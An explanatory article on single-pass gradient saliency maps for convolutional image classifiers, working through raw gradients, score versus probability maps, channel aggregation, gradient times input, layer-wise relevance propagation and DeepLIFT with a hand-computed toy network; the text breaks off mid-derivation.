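# Single-pass gradient saliency maps for convolutional networks

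## What a saliency map is and what a backward pass computes

In machine learning, a saliency map is an array that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to one output of a neural network. People usually view it as a heat map on top of the image. If a classifier labels a photograph "goldfish", the map should mark the pixels that led to that label. Gradient saliency maps get their scores from derivatives, which measure how the network's output changes with each pixel. The chain rule of calculus gives all of these derivatives in one backward pass through the network. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman proposed the simplest version for convolutional networks in 2013. Most later methods of this kind change the backward pass or process its output.

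In an older sense of the term, from the study of human vision, a saliency map predicts where people will look, and researchers check it against eye-tracking recordings. That kind of map is computed from the image without a classifier. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of saliency methods in mammography, uses a similar image-only map as a control to show how much of a result the image alone can explain. The procedure blurs the mammogram at 1 mm and at 8 mm, subtracts the 8 mm version from the 1 mm version and keeps the positive values, which leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings.

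### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional classifier turns an image into one number per class. A colour photograph is represented as an array of height × width × 3 numbers (often 224 × 224 × 3) and passes through a stack of layers, each of which applies a fairly simple function to the output of the layer before.

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, small arrays of weights that the network acquired in training. Each filter slides over the layer's input. At every position it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias:

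$$z_k(p) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{d} w_{k,c}(d)\,x_c(p+d)$$

Here $k$ indexes the filters, $c$ indexes the input channels (red, green and blue in the first layer), $p$ is the position, and $d$ runs over the cells of the filter. The same weights apply at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then sets every negative number to zero: $a = \max(0, z)$. Without some nonlinear step like this, the stack of layers would compute a single linear function. The grid of activations that one filter produces is its feature map. Pooling layers shrink the feature maps. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each small block, say 2 × 2, while average pooling takes the mean. Many experiments in this field use VGG16, a network with 16 layers of weights. For a 224 × 224 image, the feature maps at its last convolutional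 layer are 14 × 14, and each cell depends on a large patch of pixels.

At the top, one or more fully connected layers form weighted sums over everything below them. The last of these yields a class score $S_c$ for each class $c$, also known as the logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Gradient maps normally explain the class score $S_c$ rather than the probability $p_c$. The probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so a pixel could raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the score for "cat".

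### The way back

The forward pass must come first because the derivatives depend on the values it computes. The backward pass then starts at the class scores, with 1 for the chosen score $S$ and 0 for the others, and works back through the layers. At each layer, it converts the derivatives of $S$ with respect to the layer's outputs into derivatives with respect to its inputs.

In a fully connected layer, each input collects the derivatives of all the outputs it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. Convolution follows the same rule, except that a pixel feeds only those positions at which the filter covered it:

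$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_c(q)} = \sum_k\sum_d w_{k,c}(d)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_k(q-d)}$$

The ReLU works as a gate. Somani, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Propagating Transparency*, a review of gradient-based methods, write its rule with an indicator that is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}\cdot \mathbb{1}[z>0]$$

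The ReLU passes the derivative through unchanged where $z$ was positive in the forward pass and sets it to zero elsewhere. (The ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, where software conventionally uses 0.) Max pooling sends the whole derivative to the cell in each block that held the maximum, while average pooling divides it equally among the block's cells. The biases appear in none of these formulas and affect the derivative only indirectly, by pushing some $z$ above or below zero.

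The derivative of the score with respect to one input can also be read as a sum over all the paths that connect the two, as *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes. Each path adds the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. With ReLUs every slope is 0 or 1, so a single ReLU with slope 0 makes a path's contribution zero.

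A deep network has too many paths to list, so the backward pass adds up the derivatives at each layer and reuses the sums. This takes about as much computation as running the network once or twice, and it gives the derivatives for all 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image at once. Finding them by nudging one number at a time would take 150,528 additional forward passes.

A single-pass method needs one forward and one backward pass for each map. Some single-pass methods replace the true derivative at certain layers, such as the ReLU, with a modified backward rule. This hardly changes the amount of computation, but the values computed for the pixels are no longer the derivative of the score.

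### A network small enough to work by hand

Two pixels, three hidden units and one class score suffice to try the methods out on paper:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

$$S = 3h_1 - h_2 + 2h_3$$

Take the image $x = (1, 0.5)$. The first unit gets $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and keeps it. The second gets $1 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$ and keeps that too. The third gets $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, which the ReLU turns into 0. The score is therefore

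$$S = 3(1.5) - 0.5 + 2(0) = 4.$$

This tiny network has most of the features that cause trouble in large ones. The second unit lowers the class score and has a bias of −1, which belongs to neither pixel. The third unit outputs 0 for this image and would activate only if $x_2$ exceeded $x_1$, so two of the six paths from pixels to score are inactive. For the all-black image $(0, 0)$, all three hidden units and the score are 0.

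### Sensitivity and contribution

A pixel's "importance" can mean at least two things, sensitivity and contribution, and the two can rank the same pixels in opposite order. Sensitivity is how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Contribution is the share of the score, or of its difference from a reference score, that a method attributes to the pixel.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with money. Suppose a person's capital in ten years is $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the total in the second investment. If the person put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributed \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second \$10,000. The person would use the sensitivities to decide where to put the next dollar and the contributions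 to see where the money came from.

Measuring contribution also requires a baseline, a reference input that represents absent evidence. In the example, the baseline is zero dollars. For images it is often black, and this choice affects the map. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that if black has the value 0 and a method multiplies its scores by the pixel values, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, even when the network classifies it correctly.

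In a linear model, the sensitivity to input $i$ is its weight $w_i$, and its contribution against a zero baseline is $w_i x_i$. Deep networks are not linear, and Smilkov and colleagues note that a feature can have a strong effect overall but a tiny derivative at the image itself, because the score has levelled off there.

Ancona and colleagues hold that an explanation should usually give contributions, and that sensitivities suit other tasks, such as finding small changes to an image that alter its classification. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) still finds no consensus on what saliency maps are for. This affects how to interpret any evaluation, since a map that shows sensitivities correctly can fail a test designed for contributions.

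### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network uses, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person expects to see highlighted. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for separating the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which concerns language models, and the distinction applies to images with little change. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, sets the demanding standard that a map should identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

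*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road. A map that highlights the road is then faithful to the classifier, but it will score poorly against a box drawn around the car. A map of the car alone would score better, even though it leaves out part of the cause.

User studies measure plausibility, however the questions are worded. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated raw gradient maps (made from the unmodified derivative of the class score) on five-point scales. They judged whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. The students had no independent knowledge of what the networks computed, so their answers cannot show which maps were correct.

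Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to spot the errors and would do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The argument is weaker when an experimenter has arranged the data so that the relevant pixels are known in advance, but people using saliency maps in practice rarely have such data. Unfaithful explanations are a risk for images too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recounts that earlier tests found saliency methods whose maps can be insensitive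 to the network's parameters.

Faithfulness therefore has to be tested indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, stresses that each proxy for faithfulness rests on its own assumptions, and that conclusions can vary across tasks and models. For heat maps, Jacovi and Goldberg identify, without endorsing it, the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. In a deep network, this is at best roughly true. They also recommend measuring how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so there will always be some input on which it fails.

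### Methods that need many passes

Four slower methods serve as the usual comparisons. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes a raw gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

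$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x})\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The resulting contributions $R_i$ add up to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. Occlusion covers part of the image with a grey patch, records how much the output drops, then moves the patch to the next position. RISE multiplies the image by each of thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's class probability for the masked image.

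| Method | Passes for one map | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass methods | 1 forward, 1 backward | any network |
| SmoothGrad | 50 forward, 50 backward | Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 samples |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 of each | range in the original proposal |
| Occlusion | 441 forward | 64 × 64 patch, steps of 8 pixels, 224 × 224 image |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 forward | VGG16 or ResNet50 (a 50-layer network with shortcut connections) |

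The figure for integrated gradients is approximate because the number of steps needed varies by setting. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 steps sufficient on AlexNet, an older convolutional network. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which applies the method to feature maps to score concepts instead of pixels, found that 20 steps gave almost the same ranking as 300.

The difference in computation matters mainly when someone needs maps for a whole dataset, as in a large evaluation, or when maps serve as input to another vision system. For a single photograph, most people can wait for a few thousand forward passes. Cheng, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *TSGB*, measured about 26 raw gradient maps a second for VGG16 on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, the 50,000 labelled validation photographs in the standard ImageNet dataset take a little over half an hour. If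 the passes ran one after another, SmoothGrad with 50 samples would take about 27 hours, and integrated gradients with 300 steps would take nearly a week. Running the passes in batches shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of computation.

Occlusion is slower than a backward pass, but it measures an actual change in the output. Ancona and colleagues concede that the result of a backward pass is hard to relate directly to such a change. The slower methods can also disagree with each other. On a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues found that integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while occluding one pixel at a time did not. When they deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them, the occlusion ranking changed the score faster at first, but integrated gradients had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. They suggest that occlusion captures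 the effect of each pixel alone, while integrated gradients captures the effect of pixels together.

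## The raw gradient map

The simplest single-pass method scores each pixel by the size of the class score's derivative with respect to that pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model. Write the image $I$ as one long vector and suppose that the score of class $c$ is

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c.$$

In a linear model, raising a pixel by one unit changes the class score by that pixel's weight, so the pixels with the largest weights, positive or negative, affect the score most. The weights are the same for every image, so each class has only one map.

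The score of a deep network is not linear in the pixels, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it. The first-order Taylor expansion is

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^\top (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Collecting the constant terms into $b = S_c(I_0) - w^\top I_0$ gives $w^\top I + b$, the same form as before. The weights are now specific to the image $I_0$, and a single backward pass computes all of them.

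Simonyan and colleagues also describe the derivative without the linear model. In this description, pixels with large derivatives are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. They write that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object, but this is a guess about what networks learn and does not follow from the derivation.

For a greyscale image the map is the absolute value of each derivative. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the map keeps the largest magnitude:

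$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} |w_{ij,k}|.$$

The pictures in the 2013 paper average ten such maps, made from cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

### An earlier use of the same derivative

Simonyan and colleagues note that a similar technique already existed for other kinds of classifier. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of a predicted class probability at one data point. For their main test, which came from drug discovery, they trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA. They described each compound by how often each of 142 molecular substructures occurs in it. They then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds.

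The derivatives agreed well with what chemists already knew. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations had positive derivatives, and all five substructures known to counteract them had negative ones. Epoxides, a group of reactive compounds, generally raised the predicted probability of mutation, but in steroids their derivatives were just below zero. Steroids are known to be immune to this effect, and an average over all compounds would have hidden the exception.

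The derivative is harder to interpret for photographs than for substructure counts, even though the formula is the same. A chemist knows what one more epoxide group means, but a slightly brighter pixel seldom means anything by itself.

### The map for the small network

At the image $x = (1, 0.5)$ the first two hidden units of the small network are active and the third is not. The backward pass gives

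$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} = 3\cdot 2 - 1\cdot 1 = 5, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2} = 3\cdot(-1) - 1\cdot 1 = -4.$$

The gradient is $(5, -4)$, and the map of absolute values is $(5, 4)$. Around this image the score equals

$$S = 5x_1 - 4x_2 + 1,$$

where the 1 comes from the bias of the second unit. Here the Taylor expansion is exact until some ReLU switches on or off. This holds for any piecewise linear network, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out: the gradient is constant within each linear region. Two images in the same region get identical raw gradient maps, however much their pixel values differ.

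### Class score or probability

The backward pass can start from either the class score or the softmax probability, and the resulting maps can differ a great deal. Simonyan and colleagues used the score for saliency maps, but justified that choice only for another technique in the same paper, which generates an image to represent a class. They preferred the score there because the probability also depends on the other classes, and they found the images generated using the probability less striking.

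The gradient of the probability follows from two steps. Differentiating the softmax with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial S_i} = p_c(\delta_{ic} - p_i),$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i = c$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then adds up the effect of a pixel through every class score:

$$\nabla p_c = \sum_i p_c(\delta_{ic} - p_i)\,\nabla S_i = p_c\Bigl(\nabla S_c - \sum_i p_i \nabla S_i\Bigr).$$

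Lerma and Lucas (2023) present this derivation in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, and *Grad-CAM++* (2017) has the same formula for derivatives with respect to feature maps. The probability map is $p_c$ times the difference between the class's own gradient and the probability-weighted average of all classes' gradients.

The average still includes class $c$ itself. Taking it out gives a form that is easier to read:

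$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Bigl(\nabla S_c - \sum_{s\neq c}\alpha_s \nabla S_s\Bigr), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_c}.$$

In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang call the expression in the large brackets a weighted contrast. It compares the class with the other classes, giving the most probable of them the most weight.

The small network needs a second class to show the difference. Let its score be $T = 2h_1 + h_2$, which equals 3.5 for the same image and has the gradient $(5, -1)$. The first class then has a probability of about 0.62, and the gradient of that probability is

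$$0.235 \times \bigl[(5,-4) - (5,-1)\bigr] \approx (0, -0.7).$$

Pixel 1 has the highest value in the score map and zero in the probability map. It raises both scores equally, so a small change in it doesn't affect the choice between the classes. Pixel 1 therefore helps explain why the first score is high, but not why the first class beat the second.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour the probability because training minimizes a loss, a measure of error that depends on the probabilities. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of the usual loss is the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $-p_c$, whereas the gradient of one class score captures only part of the loss gradient. Adding the same function of the image to every class score can also change the score map while leaving all the probabilities unchanged, a weakness that *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023)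 exploits.

The gradient of the probability contains the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.0001 at 0.9999. The usual objection to using the probability is that this gradient vanishes when the network is confident. The factor matters little for a single raw gradient map, because it multiplies every pixel equally and drops out when the software stretches the map to a fixed colour range. It does affect comparisons and averages of maps across images. Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. Its gradient is $\nabla p_c / p_c$, so for a single image it ranks the pixels exactly as the probability does.

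Wang and Wang compared the gradients of the class score and the class probability on nine convolutional networks, using the ImageNet validation images. They shifted every pixel slightly in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, in one, two or ten steps. Following the probability's gradient raised the target class's probability and the accuracy more than following the score's gradient did. Changes in the class score did not track changes in accuracy.

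Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. They first had to correct errors in the published update equations, and they learned from the original authors that the limit on the change was 0.003, not the reported 0.001. The pattern is expected, since small steps along a function's gradient normally raise that function. The experiment shows that raising a class's score often does not help it outscore the other classes, but it cannot show that one map is more faithful than the other.

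Wang and Wang conclude that score maps are better at locating the object and probability maps are better at separating one class from another. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice between them as debated. Wang and Wang also point out that classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually leave out the softmax, so explanation tools often end up using the class score even for methods designed around the probability.

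### Signed or absolute values

A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and a negative derivative means that darkening it would. Taking the absolute value removes this distinction, so the map cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Ancona and colleagues left the raw gradient map out of their comparison for this reason.

Keeping the sign does not fully solve that problem, because the sign describes the effect of brightening the pixel, not the effect of its current value. If a black pixel has a derivative of −4, brightening it would lower the class score. Its blackness may well be evidence for the class, but a signed map would show the pixel as negative.

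Researchers commonly keep the gradient's sign on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but usually take absolute values on ImageNet. *A matter of attitude* (2023) traces this habit to experiments in which signed maps looked clearer on the digits and worse on the photographs. One likely reason is that every MNIST digit has light strokes on a dark background, so a positive derivative means much the same thing everywhere, whereas a dog in a photograph may be lighter or darker than the grass behind it. *A matter of attitude* proposes two separate maps, one for pixels that should become brighter and one for those that should become darker, which keeps the sign information without mixing the colours in one picture.

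A map's visual clarity is evidence only of its plausibility. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) provides better evidence by using networks trained to respond to a planted pattern, so the pixels behind the prediction are known. The three gradient-based methods in that comparison recovered the pattern better with absolute values on every dataset. This supports using absolute values to find where the network is sensitive, but they cannot show whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

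### Three colour channels, one value

A heat map shows one number per pixel, so a colour pixel's three derivatives must be reduced to one value. *There and Back Again* (2020) lists the sum, the largest magnitude and the norm as possible ways to do this. Many programs add up the magnitudes instead. Each rule corresponds to a different small change in colour, and two rules can rank the same pair of pixels in opposite orders. In the table, pixel A has the derivatives $(6, -5, -1)$ for red, green and blue, and pixel B has $(3, 3, 3)$.

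| Rule | Change in the score that it measures, to first order | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude | largest effect of moving one channel by one unit | 6 | 3 |
| Sum | effect of raising all three channels by one unit | 0 | 9 |
| Sum of magnitudes | largest effect if each channel may move one unit up or down | 12 | 9 |
| Euclidean norm | largest effect of a colour shift of length 1 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

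The score depends on pixel A's hue. Making the pixel redder and less green raises the score, but making it brighter has no effect, so the plain sum is zero. The 2013 rule, which takes the largest magnitude, gives pixel A a nonzero value but gives pixel B only half as much, although brightening B by one unit in every channel would change the score by 9.

Two studies can both report "gradient saliency" for the same network and image but show different maps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that studies should report their assumptions along with the heat map. For a raw gradient map, that means reporting at least which output the map explains, how it treats the gradient's sign and how it combines channels.

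### The 2013 localization result

Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to compete in the localization task of ILSVRC-2013, that year's ImageNet competition. Entrants had to name the class of an object and draw a box around it, with five guesses per image. The network was trained on 1.2 million images with class labels but no boxes.

A raw gradient map does not contain a bounding box, so one had to be constructed from it. The pixels with the highest 5% of values in the map served as samples of the object's colours, and those with the lowest 30% as samples of the background's. GraphCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, then used the two colour models to divide the whole image into object and background. The box was drawn around the largest connected piece of the object. This procedure was repeated for each of the five most probable classes.

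The map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head, so the method also segments the image by colour, which can spread the label to the rest of the body.

The entry had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which did train for localization. The entry still beat the group's 2012 entry, which had used box labels with older techniques and had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset. In 2013 this was good evidence that a classifier's gradients carry information about where an object is.

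The localisation result is weaker evidence about the maps themselves. Much of the localisation depended on GraphCut, and the paper gives no result for the same segmentation with a simpler starting point, such as the centre of the image. Some of the errors came from the classifier, which had a top-5 error of 17.7% on the validation images, because a box with the wrong class counts as a miss. Above all, the competition rewarded boxes around objects, which tests plausibility.

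### What a small change can miss

The raw gradient map relies on the assumptions that the linear approximation holds for the changes that interest the user and that a small change is the right thing to ask about.

The small network shows how the first can fail. Suppose someone turns pixel 1 black to see how much the network relies on it. The linear formula predicts that the score will fall by 5, from 4 to −1, but the first two hidden units switch off, the third switches on, and the score falls only to 1. When pixel 1 is below 0.25, the score's derivative with respect to it is −2, so even the sign has changed. The formula happens to be exact for pixel 2, and turning that pixel black raises the score to 6 as predicted. A large convolutional network has millions of ReLUs, and covering an object or even changing the lighting will switch many of them on or off.

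Baehrens and colleagues ran an early test of how far a gradient can be followed, using small images of handwritten twos and eights. They moved each digit towards the other class in equal steps along its original explanation vector, without recomputing the gradient. Some twos gained the missing strokes and turned into eights, but others did not. The vectors were less distinct on test images than on training images.

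The second assumption fails under saturation, when the output has levelled off and no longer responds to the evidence that produced it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output is 0 at $x = 0$ and rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$, where the ReLU switches off and the output stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so a raw gradient map gives the only input no importance, even though setting that input to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

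The zero gradient at $x = 2$ is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since a small change there has no effect, but wrong as a measure of the feature's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* formally requires that if an image and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero score. Raw gradients violate this requirement. Integrated gradients satisfies it, and some single-pass methods are designed to get the same benefit by modifying the backward rule.

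Saturation is likely in images because they often contain the same evidence twice. For example, a car may have two visible wheels, either of which is enough to identify it. A simple model of this is $f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ with both inputs at 1. Both derivatives are 0, so the gradient map misses both wheels. Occlusion also misses them unless the patch covers both, because covering only one doesn't change the output.

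Saturated ReLUs distort the map more than a confident softmax does. The softmax factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ shrinks the whole map but keeps the order of the pixels, whereas an inactive ReLU can remove some pixels and leave others. The resulting map still looks normal, so readers can't tell from it that pixels are missing.

Baehrens and colleagues had already encountered the problem of a zero gradient. The predicted probability can peak at the centre of a cluster of data points, where its gradient is then zero. They proposed using second derivatives there, which give the line along which the probability changes fastest but not which way to move along it. They also conceded that this fails where the function is completely flat. This often happens in ReLU networks, because the class score is linear within each region, so where its gradient is zero its second derivatives are zero too.

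## Maps that divide the score among pixels

In the investment example, each contribution was a sensitivity multiplied by an amount of money. Gradient times input does the same for an image, multiplying each derivative by the value of its pixel:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the input became zero. A positive value means setting the pixel to zero would, to first order, lower the score, so the pixel currently counts in favor of the class.

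In the small network, the gradient $(5, -4)$ and the image $(1, 0.5)$ give the products 5 and −2. They add up to 3, but the score is 4. The missing 1 comes from the bias of the second hidden unit.

### When the products add up to the score

A ReLU network without biases leaves no such remainder. Multiplying every pixel by a positive number $k$ multiplies every weighted sum in the network by $k$. The same ReLUs stay active, and the class score also grows by the factor $k$:

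$$S(kx) = k\,S(x).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and then setting $k = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = S(x).$$

This is completeness, and it holds exactly at any image where the derivative exists. It also holds for networks with max pooling or average pooling, because both scale with their inputs. The softmax doesn't, so the result applies to class scores and not to probabilities. Without its bias, the second hidden unit of the small network would output 1.5 instead of 0.5, and the score would be $4.5 - 1.5 = 3$, which is the sum of the two products.

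Nearly all trained networks have biases, though, and some are easy to overlook. Batch normalization, a common layer that shifts and rescales activations using averages from training, also adds constants that act as biases. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret report in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Gradient times input can therefore leave a large part of the score unassigned, and the map does not show that this part is missing.

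### Relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, make completeness a requirement at every layer. The output unit starts with a "relevance" equal to the score. Each layer then passes its relevance down to the layer below, and the total must stay the same all the way to the pixels:

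$$S = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

Many rules satisfy this equation, including some useless ones. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as it, so the map of a positive score could never show evidence against the class. Giving every pixel an equal share would also be complete. Completeness therefore can't by itself show that a map is faithful.

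Their basic rule, which later papers call the z-rule, divides a unit's relevance according to what each input fed into it during the forward pass. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and connects to unit $k$ with weight $w_{ik}$, it receives from $k$ the amount

$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k,$$

and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds. The denominator may be close to zero, so a variant called the ε-rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to its magnitude.

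In the small network, the score of 4 is the sum of 4.5 from the first hidden unit, −0.5 from the second and 0 from the third, and these contributions become the units' relevances. The first unit's input of 1.5 is the sum of 2 from pixel 1 and −0.5 from pixel 2, so its relevance of 4.5 splits into 6 and −1.5. The second unit's input of 0.5 is the sum of 1 from pixel 1, 0.5 from pixel 2 and −1 from the bias. If the bias counts as one more input, the relevance of −0.5 splits into −1, −0.5 and +1. In total, pixel 1 gets 5, pixel 2 gets −2 and the bias gets 1, the same values as in gradient times input.

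### Why the two maps are identical

The match is not a coincidence. Shrikumar and colleagues proved it in 2016 for networks of ReLU and pooling layers, as did Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. The proof works backwards from the output and shows that at every layer

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}.$$

For the output unit, this only states that its relevance is the score. Suppose that it holds for the units $j$ of some layer, whose inputs before the ReLU are $z_j$, with the bias included. The z-rule then gives a unit $i$ in the layer below

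$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}.$$

The ratio $a_j/z_j$ is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, which equals the slope of the ReLU. The last sum is therefore the chain rule for $\partial S/\partial a_i$, so the formula holds one layer further down. At a max pooling layer, the relevance goes entirely to the cell that held the maximum, as the derivative does. At the pixels, the activation $a_i$ is the pixel value $x_i$, so the formula becomes gradient times input.

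The equality depends on including the bias in the denominator. If the second hidden unit of the small network divides its relevance between only the two pixels, the pixels receive about 5.67 and −1.67. These values add up to 4, but they no longer equal the products of gradient and input.

The match between the ε-rule and gradient times input also depends on the ReLU. Ancona and colleagues show that for any nonlinear function $f$, the ε-rule is equivalent to a backward pass that replaces the slope $f'(z)$ with $f(z)/z$, followed by multiplication by the input. A sigmoid, an older S-shaped function, outputs 0.5 at $z = 0$, so this ratio becomes very large when $z$ is near zero. In their tests on handwritten digits, the resulting maps concentrated on a few pixels and were not meaningful.

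When the conditions hold, the z-rule and gradient-times-input are the same calculation, so agreement between their maps is not evidence for either one. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) therefore count the z-rule as a gradient method in *When Explanations Lie*. But the name "layer-wise relevance propagation" (LRP) also covers other rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the fully connected layer and a rule that weights positive and negative contributions separately in the convolutional layers. The proof does not cover such combinations, or the rule that passes on only positive contributions. If a paper reports "LRP" without naming the rules, readers cannot tell which method it used.

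### DeepLIFT

Multiplying the gradient by the input does not fix saturation. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the derivative is zero, so the product is also zero.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a second problem, which arises at thresholds. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs 0 until its input exceeds 10. At an input of 9.99, gradient times input assigns the input a contribution of 0. At 10.01, it assigns a contribution of 10.01, although the output is only 0.01, because the bias contributes −10.

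They found this effect in a convolutional network that classified simulated DNA sequences, into which they had inserted known patterns. The gradient-times-input values jumped once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern beyond a certain strength, but changed little as the match grew stronger.

Their method, DeepLIFT, avoids both problems by comparing the image with a baseline. It runs the network on each and records the difference $\Delta$ at every unit. The backward pass then uses "multipliers" where ordinary backpropagation uses derivatives. For a weighted sum the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU or another function of one input, the Rescale rule sets it to the slope of the straight line between the two recorded points:

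$$m = \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta z} = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the unit's input for the baseline image. If $z$ and $\bar z$ are nearly equal, the derivative replaces the ratio. Multipliers combine through the layers as derivatives do, and a pixel's contribution is its total multiplier times $x_i - \bar x_i$. The contributions add up to $S(x) - S(\bar x)$ by design. The baseline needs its own forward pass, but that pass can be reused for every image explained against the same baseline.

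In the saturation example with baseline 0, the input to the ReLU is $1 - x$. It falls from 1 to −1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is $-1/-2 = 0.5$. The two subtractions have multipliers of −1 each:

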